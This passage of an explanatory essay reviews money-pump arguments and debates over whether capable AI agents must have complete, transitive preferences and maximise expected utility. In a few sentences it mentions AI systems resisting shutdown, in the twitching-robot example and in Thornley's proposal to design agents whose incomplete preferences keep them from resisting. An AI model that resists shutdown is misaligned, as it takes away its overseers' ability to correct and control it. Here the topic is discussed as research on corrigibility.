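Preferences can also violate transitivity without forming a cycle. A second customer, who cares only about taste, is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. The upfront pump doesn't work on them directly. But if they would pay more than 2 cents to have three lumps rather than one, small discounts turn their preferences into a cycle. They prefer one lump to two lumps minus a cent, two lumps minus a cent to three lumps minus 2 cents, and three lumps minus 2 cents to one lump.

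This construction assumes that a cent is enough to break a tie, which is itself a piece of transitivity, as Gustafsson concedes. His alternative uses three gambles on the same three equally possible events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble Y | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |
| Gamble Z | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |

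X is better than Y if event 3 happens and equally good otherwise. Likewise, Y is better than Z if event 2 happens, and Z is better than X if event 1 happens. An agent that prefers a gamble whenever it is never worse and sometimes better therefore prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and the upfront pump works on that cycle.

### Three ways of choosing

A myopic chooser treats each choice as if it were the only one. A sophisticated chooser uses backward induction, predicting what it would do later and choosing now based on that prediction. A resolute chooser adopts a plan at the start and sticks to it, even at points where it would have chosen differently without the plan.

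The one-cent trades exploit the myopic customer but not the sophisticated one, and the upfront pump does the reverse. A myopic customer won't pay a cent to keep a cup they already have, and won't swap one lump for two. They then accept three lumps for free and leave with a cup they prefer. So to exploit customers, a barista needs to know how they plan as well as what they like.

Having a plan is not enough to prevent a sure loss if the customer doesn't check whether they will follow it. Gustafsson calls choosing a plan without this check naive choice. A naive customer facing the one-cent trades might plan to stop at two lumps and then find the third offer too attractive to refuse.

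A resolute customer can plan to refuse everything, and keeps the cup and the money in both cases.

### A pump against violations of independence

Independence requires that mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options not reverse the preference between them. Suppose an agent prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing. It also prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, since it might get nothing either way and $3 million is the better prize. The second pair of options is the first pair with a 1/3 chance of nothing mixed into each, so these preferences violate independence.

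No utility function fits both preferences. If winning nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1m) > ½ u($3m). The second requires ⅓ u($3m) > ⅔ u($1m). Multiplying both sides of the second inequality by 3/2 gives ½ u($3m) > u($1m), which contradicts the first.

The pump starts with an agent that holds a ticket whose payout depends on a die roll. If the die shows 5 or 6, the ticket is worthless. If it shows 1 to 4, the agent gets to flip a coin, and heads pays $3 million. The ticket therefore gives the agent a 1/3 chance of $3 million. Before the roll, a dealer offers to leave if the agent pays $1, and the agent knows what the dealer will do if it refuses.

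- **Pay $1.** The dealer leaves.
  - Die shows 1–4: the agent flips the coin for $3 million.
  - Die shows 5–6: the agent gets nothing.
- **Refuse.** The dealer stays.
  - Die shows 1–4: the dealer offers $1 million in exchange for the coin flip.
    - Accept: the agent gets $1 million.
    - Refuse: the agent flips the coin for $3 million.
  - Die shows 5–6: the agent gets nothing.

A sophisticated agent knows that it would accept the $1 million if the dealer offered it. Refusing to pay would therefore leave it with a 2/3 chance of $1 million. It would rather have its ticket and a dollar less, so it pays.

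| Plan | Die 1–4, heads | Die 1–4, tails | Die 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $3 million − $1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Refuse, then take the $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Refuse, then keep the coin flip | $3 million | $0 | $0 |

If the agent pays, it ends up exactly a dollar worse off than under the last plan in every column. It can't gain anything by paying, because it keeps the ticket it already had.

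This pump works only if the agent's preference reverses outright. An agent might instead prefer the sure million to the coin flip but be indifferent between the two diluted gambles. Gustafsson extends the pump to this agent by slightly reducing the million. The agent still prefers the reduced sure prize to the coin flip, but now prefers the diluted gamble with a chance of $3 million to the other diluted gamble. This step assumes, among other things, that making one prize in a gamble worse makes the gamble worse.

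A similar pump works on a common preference. In the Ellsberg paradox, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a $100 ticket on red to one on black, but prefer a ticket on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the ticket with a known chance of winning.

Suppose such a person gets the "red or yellow" ticket if a fair coin lands heads and the "black" ticket if it lands tails. After the flip, a dealer will offer to swap "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", or "black" for "red", for 2 cents. The person would accept either swap. But before the flip, their chance of winning $100 is ½ whether they swap or not. If the shares of red, black and yellow balls are r, b and y, the chance is ½(r + y) + ½b without swapping and ½(b + y) + ½r with it, and both equal ½ because the shares add up to 1. The person foresees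 that they would pay 2 cents for nothing, so they pay the dealer 1 cent at the start to go away.

The coffee customer and the agent with the $3 million ticket fare as follows:

| Chooser | One-cent trades | Upfront pump | $3 million ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Caught | Escapes | Escapes |
| Sophisticated | Escapes | Caught | Caught |
| Resolute | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

A myopic ticket holder refuses to pay the dollar and takes the $1 million if the die comes up right. It has traded its ticket for a gamble it originally liked less, but it hasn't paid for anything it could have kept for free.

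### What the resolute chooser rejects

The resolute agent refuses to pay the dollar and then keeps the coin flip, even though at that moment it would rather have the million. It therefore rejects what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the assumption that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. Sophisticated choosers accept this assumption, so they ignore any earlier plan once the die has landed.

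Gustafsson finds six versions of resoluteness in the literature and rejects them all as defences. If the agent still prefers the million, it acts against its own preference by turning it down. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, it escapes by giving up the ones the argument was meant to criticise. If the plan makes it physically unable to accept, binding itself was an option the decision tree left out, and the dealer could look for a case where binding costs more than it saves.

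These objections are good if the question is whether the original preferences are rational, but they are weaker as predictions about machines. A programmer could write software that commits itself to a plan at the start of a negotiation and carries it out, and the dealer wouldn't get the dollar even if doing so were irrational. Bales notes that results about rationality might rest on assumptions that are false of AI systems, though he suspects that the arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence carry over. At the very least, whether a given pump works on an agent depends on more than its preferences.

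### Why continuity has no pump

Suppose someone prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but wouldn't accept any risk of death to get the second bar. This violates continuity, which requires them to accept the risk if it is small enough.

They would also rather have two bars minus a cent than one bar, assuming again that preferences come with a margin. And they would rather have one bar than any gamble between two bars and death. So if they have two bars and a one-in-a-thousand risk of death, they will pay a cent to remove the risk. They will pay the same cent to remove any smaller risk, even one in a trillion.

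Someone who pays to remove a risk of death gets something for their money, so the payment isn't a sure loss. Bales calls this quasi-exploitation. The reverse case is a person who values some prize so highly that they will pay a fixed sum for any chance of it. A seller can make that chance as small as they like, but not zero. Gustafsson thinks rational agents should avoid both kinds of deal. He proposes a separate principle against them, which he admits may be less plausible than the rule against paying for what you could have kept for free.

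Violating continuity alone need not expose an agent to a sure loss. An agent that ranks options by the chance of death and considers candy only to break ties violates continuity but satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. Every trade it accepts moves it up a single fixed ranking, so no series of trades can bring it back to where it started with less money.

An advanced AI system could plausibly violate continuity. Bales imagines one built to promote wellbeing that regards the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so will pay some fixed price to reduce any chance of it. The system still probably wouldn't give £100 to a con artist who promised infinite value in return, because paying a stranger who is probably lying is unlikely to be the best way to pursue infinite value. So it's unclear that competition or training would remove the violation. Some mathematical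 models of agents do without continuity and could be used instead, but Bales worries that a model with fewer constraints would predict less.

### When does a run of trades count as a loss?

Every pump above rests on the assumption that the agent ends up with what it could have had anyway, minus some money. Whether the two outcomes are otherwise the same depends on what the agent cares about.

In Bales's example, an agent pays a penny for each trade from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple. These trades no longer form a cycle once each outcome has a date. A banana at time 1 may be better than an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 better than a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 better than a carrot at time 3. These are six different outcomes, each appearing in only one comparison. Suppose the agent values each of the three preferred holdings at 5 pence and any other at nothing.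 Trading gives it 15 pence of value for 3 pence in fees, while keeping the apple throughout would have given it only 5 pence of value.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah turned this into a general argument in 2018. Take any agent and write down everything it does. Then define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

u(h) = 1 if the agent acts in h exactly as it actually did, and 0 otherwise

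The agent's behaviour maximises the expected value of u, because any other behaviour would have scored 0. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* concludes that any observed history of behaviour is consistent with coherence. That includes behaviour that isn't aimed at anything, so an agent can be an expected utility maximiser in this sense without being goal-directed.

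Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. It perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to the twitches it actually makes, even though it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible and wouldn't resist if someone switched it off. The function doesn't help anyone predict the next twitch, because they have to see the twitches before they can write it down.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument but argues that it misses a connection. On this view, a system is goal-directed when treating it as an expected utility maximiser is the most efficient way to predict it. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it's much quicker to ask what you would do if you wanted to win. A short program that prints "twitch" predicts the twitching robot as well as one that models the entire world and selects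 the twitch with the highest utility.

This gives the idea of a utility maximiser some content, but the answer depends on who is doing the predicting. One objection in the discussion below the post is that many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things. The post also offers a version based on the length of the shortest predictive program, which depends much less on the observer, though finding that program for a complicated system is another matter. (Katja Grace's reply to Shah is different, and concerns the pressure on agents that already have goals to become more coherent.)

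In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) argues that the problem arises when the axioms are applied to observed behaviour. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment between mutually exclusive outcomes. If you could ask an agent to compare complete histories of the world in pairs, its answers could form a cycle, which would violate the axioms. But only one history happens, so watching the agent can't reveal such a cycle. To say that behaviour over time is incoherent, you need to decide what counts as an outcome, and Ngo considers two possibilities.

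An outcome could be a whole trajectory, meaning everything that happens from the beginning of the universe to the end. Ngo's example is an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are trajectories, this agent prefers those in which it travels in a circle, and nothing it did could count as incoherent.

Alternatively, an outcome could be the state of the world at an instant. This does rule out the round trip. Let V be the value to the agent of being in each city, in dollars, including whatever it expects to do from there. If it could always have stayed put, its three payments imply:

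- V(San Jose) − 50 ≥ V(San Francisco)
- V(Berkeley) − 50 ≥ V(San Jose)
- V(San Francisco) − 50 ≥ V(Berkeley)

Adding these up, the values cancel and leave −150 ≥ 0, which is impossible.

But the cancellation requires San Francisco to be the same outcome in the first line and the last. As Ngo points out, the agent never returns to exactly the same state. It's older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. If the last line refers to this later state, the three inequalities imply only that being back in San Francisco after the trip is worth at least $150 more than being there before it. That would be odd, but it doesn't contradict any theorem. We get a contradiction only if we treat the two states as the same because we think the differences don't matter.

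Ngo also objects that many sensible goals aren't about states. Someone might want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. You couldn't tell from a snapshot of the world whether they had succeeded, because the records for earlier years could be missing or forged. Ngo credits Shah with the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who value keeping promises for its own sake also care about more than the final state.

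Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the post's general argument. The round-trip example doesn't depend on the details of those definitions. It shows that a judgement about which differences matter has to come from outside the axioms.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes distinguishes preferences about future states of the world from all other preferences. An agent that has preferences about future states but doesn't act like a utility maximiser over them will be less effective at getting what it wants. The money pump therefore works against an agent that only wants to be in San Francisco next week with as much money as possible. If the agent wants the trip itself, the fact that it ended up back where it started doesn't show that it made a mistake.

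Gustafsson responds to the objection that any preferences can be made coherent by redescribing the outcomes. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. For example, he argues that it is irrational to care for its own sake about whether you could have had something earlier, so an agent can't escape a money pump by treating "one lump minus a cent" as a different outcome when one lump was available for free. This rule gives the axioms content as standards for criticising people. It helps predict what AI systems will do only if they care about the things that philosophers think it's reasonable to care about, and the theorems don't show that they will.

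To infer anything about an agent's behaviour from the claim that it is unexploitable, we need to know which differences between outcomes matter to it, including whether it cares about dates, routes and memories or only about what it has at the end. We also need to know that it values whatever it hands over and that its goals stay fixed during the trades, because an agent whose tastes change may pay to undo its own earlier purchase. If the trades are gambles, we must specify its credences too, since Bales notes that an observer who can choose them freely can explain any behaviour, even after fixing the utilities.

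These claims need evidence beyond the trades in question. Bales suggests studying current training methods for clues about what later systems will want, or arguing that capable agents tend to have fairly simple utility functions.

Suppose a company builds a purchasing system to end each quarter with as much copper and cash as possible, and the system's behaviour in other tasks suggests that it pursues this goal. If the system swaps one batch of copper for another, then for a third, then buys back the first, and ends the quarter with the same copper and $3,000 less cash, it has lost $3,000. If its real goal were to keep three suppliers in business, the same trades might have been worth $3,000.

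## Can an agent be unexploitable without maximising expected utility?

Suppose a tenant has to choose between a city flat at $1,000 a month and a seaside flat. They would rather pay $1,000 than $1,010 for the seaside flat, but at either rent they have no preference between it and the city flat.

The tenant has incomplete preferences, and no utility function fits them. The seaside flat at $1,000 must have a higher utility than the same flat at $1,010. If having no preference meant having equal utilities, the city flat's utility would have to equal both. So if this tenant can avoid every money pump, an agent can be unexploitable without being an expected utility maximiser. (This takes flats and rents as the outcomes. As the twitching robot showed, an observer who counts whole histories as outcomes can fit a utility function to anything.)

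In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley (posting as EJT) distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may still be undecided if an extra dollar comes with the egg. If they have to choose, they will pick one, perhaps arbitrarily, but that doesn't show they were indifferent.

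### Thornley's charge

Writers on AI safety often claim that there are theorems showing that any agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists, and examines the results people usually cite.

| Theorem | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | An agent can be represented as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy the four axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
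| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Similar results from other axioms; Savage also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Incoherent credences, or plans to update them badly, make a sure loss possible | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | Any constraint on preferences |
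| Complete Class | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, none of them zero | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which it assumes |

Thornley traces the claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from a lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Thornley finds that Omohundro overlooked completeness and continuity in this derivation. Omohundro also based his argument about gambles on an earlier paper that assumed every axiom except independence.

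A critic in the comments replied that these results are obviously theorems about coherence, and that hardly anyone thinks they prove that every advanced AI will maximise expected utility. The critic noted that a powerful system could violate an axiom in one trivial case that never comes up. Thornley answered that he was denying the weaker claim that every agent that can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. Whatever we call the theorems, the dispute is then about whether an agent like the tenant would pursue a dominated strategy in any possible situation.

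Money-pump arguments try to give a reason why an agent's preferences should be complete. Completeness is especially important because, as Thornley notes, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it.

### Swapping flats

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump for completeness in 1997. Suppose the tenant has a lease on the seaside flat at $1,000. The landlord offers to swap it for the city flat. If the tenant accepts, the landlord will offer to swap the city flat for the seaside flat at $1,010. The tenant knows all this in advance.

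| Choices | Final lease |
|---|---|
| Refuse the first swap | Seaside, $1,000 |
| Accept the first, refuse the second | City, $1,000 |
| Accept both | Seaside, $1,010 |

The tenant's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. Making both would leave the tenant paying $10 a month more for the flat they started with. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* calls such a pump non-forcing and notes that it is a poor scheme for the exploiter, who may only have traded one flat for the other. A tenant who tossed a coin at each offer would accept both swaps a quarter of the time.

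Thornley proposes a rule that removes even this risk: never choose something you like less than an option you have already turned down.

1. The landlord offers the city flat. Suppose the tenant accepts, and so turns down the seaside flat at $1,000.
2. The landlord offers the seaside flat at $1,010. The tenant likes this less than the lease they turned down, so the rule excludes it.
3. The tenant keeps the city flat. They have no preference between it and the seaside flat at $1,010, so this doesn't go against any preference.

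The resolute chooser with the $3 million ticket had to turn down a sum it wanted more at that moment, whereas the tenant uses the memory of the old lease only to break a tie.

Thornley proves that the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can use backward induction. Suppose the agent passed up X to reach a choice between Y and Z. Since it looked ahead, at least one of Y and Z must be not worse than X. Now suppose the agent prefers Y to Z, but the rule excludes Y for being worse than X. By transitivity, Z is also worse than X, which contradicts the requirement that at least one of the two is not.

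Gustafsson thinks a stronger pump can defend completeness. His argument again assumes Decision-Tree Separability, so leases the tenant has already given up don't count. At the second offer, the tenant can reach only the city flat and the seaside flat at $1,010, so choosing the more expensive seaside lease isn't irrational. Yet accepting both swaps is irrational. Gustafsson holds that an irrational series of choices must contain an irrational choice, because it's hard to see what the fault could be if each choice was rational. He concludes that the first swap must be the mistake.

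This gives him a general requirement that an agent keep what it has if the alternative is a later choice between a worse version of that thing and something the agent can't compare with it. He uses this requirement to build a money pump that requires a particular choice from the agent at every step.

Thornley replies that agents following his rule are also immune to this pump, because they can accept the first swap and rely on themselves to refuse the second. Gustafsson's argument would support the prediction that AI systems will have complete preferences only if separability describes how those systems actually choose. Bales suspects that the case for completeness does carry over from rationality to prediction. That is plausible for a trading program that stores only its current holdings, because it can't apply Thornley's rule. But it would be easy to give the program a log of the offers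 it has turned down, and being capable doesn't prevent a system from using one.

### Refusing every swap that isn't an improvement

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth had earlier proposed a rule that requires no memory. The agent trades only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. A tenant who follows this rule refuses the first swap and keeps the seaside flat at $1,000.

Thornley points out that a tenant who follows this rule can miss a saving under a different series of offers. Suppose the tenant starts with the seaside flat at $1,010 a month. The landlord offers the city flat and, if the tenant accepts, will then offer the seaside flat at $1,000. The tenant doesn't prefer the city flat, so they refuse the first swap and keep paying $1,010. They are no worse off than when they started, but accepting both swaps would have saved them $10 a month.

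Thornley's own rule, as first stated, doesn't prevent this either, because a tenant who stays put hasn't turned down anything better. In a later discussion he extended it into what he calls the Caprice Rule. Under this rule, an agent rules out any series of trades if another available series leads to something it prefers, and chooses freely among the rest.

| Rule | Starting at $1,000 by the sea | Starting at $1,010 by the sea |
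|---|---|---|
| Choose freely when there is no preference | May end up paying $1,010 by the sea | May stay at $1,010 |
| Trade only for strict improvements | Keeps the flat at $1,000 | Stays at $1,010 |
| Never take less than you have turned down | City flat, or seaside at $1,000 | May stay at $1,010 |
| Caprice Rule | City flat, or seaside at $1,000 | City flat, or seaside at $1,000 |

### The Complete Class Theorem

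One critic offered the Complete Class Theorem as a counterexample to the claim in Thornley's title. The theorem assumes completeness and transitivity, so the critic supplied a money pump for each. In the pump for transitivity, an agent with cyclic preferences pays a penny for each trade around the cycle. For completeness, the critic proposed swapping goods the agent couldn't compare in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, assuming that an agent with no preference wouldn't object.

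Thornley answered that an agent with no preference can still refuse a swap, and that his rule specifies when it should. He added that the argument from the cycle establishes only acyclicity, which is weaker than transitivity. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, their preferences are acyclic but not transitive, because transitivity would require them to prefer A to C.

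Another commenter tried to exploit this pattern by having the agent choose between A and C. If it picks C, it pays a cent to swap C for B and another cent to swap B for A. It ends up with A and 2 cents less than if it had picked A at the start. But an agent that knows these offers are coming will see that picking C means ending up with A minus 2 cents, so it will pick A.

The first critic also asked for a concrete example of an agent that was incoherent but not dominated. Thornley described one with the same preferences as the tenant and showed where the theorem's proof would fail. The proof takes a policy's utility in each possible circumstance and treats these numbers as the coordinates of a point in space. Much as in the geometric proof of the Dutch book theorem, a flat sheet separates the available policies from those that would dominate the agent's policy, and the angle of the sheet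 gives the probabilities. The tenant has no utility function, so the proof can't represent their policy as a point or place the sheet.

The critic's proposal therefore depends on the completeness pump succeeding. If the tenant can escape that pump, the Complete Class Theorem doesn't apply to them.

### A contract over pizza

Wentworth has since changed his mind about incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that such preferences do lead to dominated strategies, and that an agent with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them.

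In their example, John and David are sharing a pizza. They will get several chances to swap it for one with another topping, and will swap only if both of them prefer the new topping. Three of the toppings have these utilities:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Together, they have the tenant's preferences, with anchovy in place of the city flat.

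Before any offers arrive, they could sign a contract in which John agrees to let mushroom go for anchovy and David agrees to let anchovy go for pepperoni. This might be a bad deal for David if offers of pepperoni are much more common than offers of anchovy. So they randomise, with each promise taking effect only with some probability, and choose the probabilities so that their overall chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same. The contract then only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni. Suppose it moves 10 percentage points:

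| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without contract | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| With contract | 30% | 30% | 40% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has no preference between a third option and either of them. If an agent's preferences have no such gaps, a utility function can represent them. They conclude that preferences stop changing under such contracts only once the agent is a utility maximiser. Their utility function ranks a finite list of outcomes, though, so showing that the agent maximises expected utility would still require an argument for independence.

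Wentworth and Lorell present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. If John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no pair of probabilities that suits them both. John and David also judge each swap without considering later ones, yet they sign a contract entirely for the sake of later swaps. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination could be realistic if the planning for a short-sighted agent comes from a designer, evolution or a training process.

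Thornley replied that the contract helps only because John and David are using Wentworth's old rule. If they used the Caprice Rule and knew that an offer of pepperoni would follow, they would accept the anchovy without a contract. If they didn't know, they would have no reason to sign one. Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead without knowing exactly which trades it will get. Thornley answered by treating the uncertain future as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance of a later pepperoni offer, swapping mushroom for anchovy gives John and David a gamble between anchovy and pepperoni. He argued that they should swap if they prefer this gamble to mushroom, and that if they have no preference between the two, neither choice is dominated.

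Another participant disagreed, because the gamble never gives John and David anything they like less than mushroom and sometimes gives them something they like more. Shouldn't they be required to take it? Thornley showed that this principle leads to trouble. Consider four options for the tenant, two of which depend on a coin toss:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | City, $1,000 | City, $1,000 |
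| 2 | City, $1,010 | Seaside, $990 |
| 3 | Seaside, $1,000 | Seaside, $1,000 |
| 4 | Seaside, $1,010 | City, $990 |

Option 1 is better than option 2 on heads, and the tenant can't compare the two on tails, so the principle requires the tenant to prefer option 1. It likewise requires them to prefer 2 to 3, 3 to 4, and 4 to 1. These preferences form a cycle, so the principle would expose the tenant to a money pump, even though it is meant to protect them from dominated choices.

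A different principle does count somewhat against having preference gaps. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two envelopes contains the seaside lease, and the city lease goes in the other. The lease in the first envelope is always $10 cheaper than the one in the second. The tenant has no preference between the two leases, however the coin landed. But each envelope gives them an even chance of either flat, and both flats cost less if they come from the first envelope.

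Francis and Gustafsson argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that rationality requires preferring the first envelope. If they are right, an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still be required to respond to small improvements in some gambles. But choosing the second envelope wouldn't be a sure loss, because the tenant can't end up with a lease they like less than the one they passed up.

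### Petersen's result

Petersen (2023) responded to Wentworth and Lorell in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proving that agents with gaps can avoid both of the landlord's traps. He calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would have permitted it to. This is a stronger condition than never being forced into a loss.

Petersen's rule builds on Strong Maximality, a rule from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. An agent following Strong Maximality discards any option it likes less than another available option, then any option it considers exactly as good as one it has already discarded. For example, suppose the tenant considers a second seaside flat exactly as good as the first at $1,010, but can't compare it with the first at $1,000. If all three options are available,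 the tenant discards the second flat along with the $1,010 lease. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker. When several plans are acceptable, the agent must choose one that it didn't earlier rank below another of them.

The agent's preferences don't have to be transitive. They only have to avoid cycles in which the agent likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. Bradley shows that this condition is necessary and sufficient for Strong Maximality to always leave the agent an option to choose.

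What else the agent needs depends on how it plans:

- A naive chooser is invulnerable when it faces no uncertainty. Under uncertainty it is invulnerable if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards.
- A sophisticated chooser is invulnerable with or without uncertainty, even if the chances do depend on its plans.
- A resolute chooser is invulnerable by construction, because it never carries out a plan that it ranked below another at the start.

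These results cover agents that have sharp credences and face finite decision trees whose structure they know. If the agent doesn't know that accepting the city flat will lead to a cheaper seaside lease, it may miss the saving, but so could an agent with complete preferences.

### Would an agent close its gaps?

An agent that avoids exploitation in this way might still end up with complete preferences, either because following the rule gradually closes the gaps in its preferences or because the agent decides to close them.

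Petersen imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't show that it prefers hay. A critic objected that if an agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete, the initial gap in its preferences makes little practical difference. That's a fair point about the rest of the plan, but it doesn't help anyone predict the agent's next plan. A tenant who chooses the city flat over the seaside flat at $1,000 this year may choose the seaside flat at the same price next year. An observer who saw both choices might assign the two options equal utility and wrongly predict that the tenant would always choose the city flat if the seaside flat cost $1,010.

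The agent can become less free to choose when it discovers options it hadn't thought of, because it must avoid anything worse than what it has already passed up. Petersen shows that this effect is limited. Suppose the options fall into groups, such as seaside leases and city leases, and the agent can compare options within a group but never across groups. If its preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, it can still choose freely among at least one option from each group, however many choices it faces.

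Closing a gap on purpose would neither help nor hurt an agent that already avoids dominated plans. If the tenant resolved to always choose the city flat when both rents were $1,000, they would never get a flat they liked less than one they had passed up. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, since changing them would lead to choices they currently dislike. Thornley concedes that this reason doesn't apply to gaps. Something minor could therefore decide whether an agent closes its gaps, such as whether a full ranking takes less memory than a record of past offers.

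Designers might want an agent to have incomplete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell took up the question because Thornley had proposed using such preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

A training process acting on a short-sighted agent might close gaps, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but Thornley showed that this depends on which offers the agent meets. Suppose the tenant has to choose between the two flats at $1,000 without knowing what comes next. Half the time, taking the city flat would lead to an offer of the seaside flat at $990. The other half, taking the seaside flat would lead to an offer of the city flat at $990. If the tenant takes the seaside flat with probability p, their chance of ending up with a flat they could have had for $10 less is

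½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

Closing the gap would only change p, so it wouldn't help. If the first situation came up 60% of the time, always taking the city flat would reduce the chance of the mistake to 40%. The tenant could reduce it further only by looking ahead, and a tenant who looks ahead can avoid the mistake without closing the gap.

So even if immunity to money pumps is convergent, it doesn't follow that expected utility maximisation is too. Pressure to avoid losses may give complete preferences to systems that can't plan or remember, but a system that can do both can become immune without them. If we know only that a tenant is unexploitable, we can predict that they won't knowingly swap their way from paying $1,000 to paying $1,010 for the same flat, but not that there is some exact rent at which they would switch from the sea to the city.

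## Why expect capable agents to become unexploitable?

The theorems show which agents could lose money and get nothing in return, but they give no reason to think these agents will change. People who expect them to change cite rivals who profit from an agent's mistakes, the agent's own efforts to improve itself, and the work of its developers. These pressures differ in how much incoherence they could remove.

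### Exploiters

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a 2017 Arbital essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how an exploiter could take advantage of a common pattern of choices called the Allais paradox. In experiments, most people choose $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million, but choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with a coin toss in front of it, so these choices violate independence.

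Suppose a dealer is about to toss a coin. On heads, the customer gets nothing. On tails, the customer gets $1 million if a switch is at A, and a 90% chance of $5 million if it's at B. The switch starts at A.

1. Before the toss, the customer is choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. They pay a cent to move the switch to B.
2. The coin lands tails. Now the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back to A.

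The customer has paid 2 cents and the switch is back where it started. If the coin had landed heads, they would have paid 1 cent for nothing. Someone who expected the second offer would have kept their first cent, but the dealer can look for customers who don't plan ahead.

Omohundro argues that rivals have an incentive to search for exploitable flaws and concentrate on them. A business that keeps losing money through such a flaw must change its behaviour or eventually run out of money. He thinks natural selection works similarly, because a species gains by discovering irrational behaviour in its competitors, and selection then tends to remove that behaviour. This supports the claim that agents tend to lose the incoherences that others are exploiting, but not much more, because the same pressure doesn't apply to the rest.

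AI systems might face more thorough exploiters than people do. Bales raises the possibility of an adversary obtaining a system's source code. The adversary might then run a private copy and test a million offers on it before making a real one. He notes that because an adversary could target any exploitable preference, the threat might seem to favour full immunity over protection from only the most common losses.

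### Losses without an adversary

An agent can also waste resources when nobody is trying to take them. Omohundro's traveller, whose preferences among three cities form a loop, burns fuel and time going round and round even if no one charges for the moves.

Yudkowsky's more interesting example has no visible circle. Robert, a hospital administrator, has a budget of $100 million. He cares about saving as many lives as possible, counts every life equally, and doesn't care about money except for what it can buy. His options include these:

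| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses to insert central lines hygienically | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | about $33,000 |
| A liver transplant for a boy called Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

Suppose Robert has $1 million left, spends it on the transplant, and turns down the dialysis machine and the training. He acts as if a life were worth at least $1 million when he buys the transplant, but at most $33,000 when he turns down the machine, so no single price fits both decisions. He could have bought the machine and the training for $110,000, saved 103 people instead of one, and had $890,000 left to spend on others.

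The same thing happens whenever Robert pays more per life for one option than another would have cost. If he moves M dollars from options that cost p per life to options that cost a smaller amount q, the number of extra lives saved is

M/q − M/p

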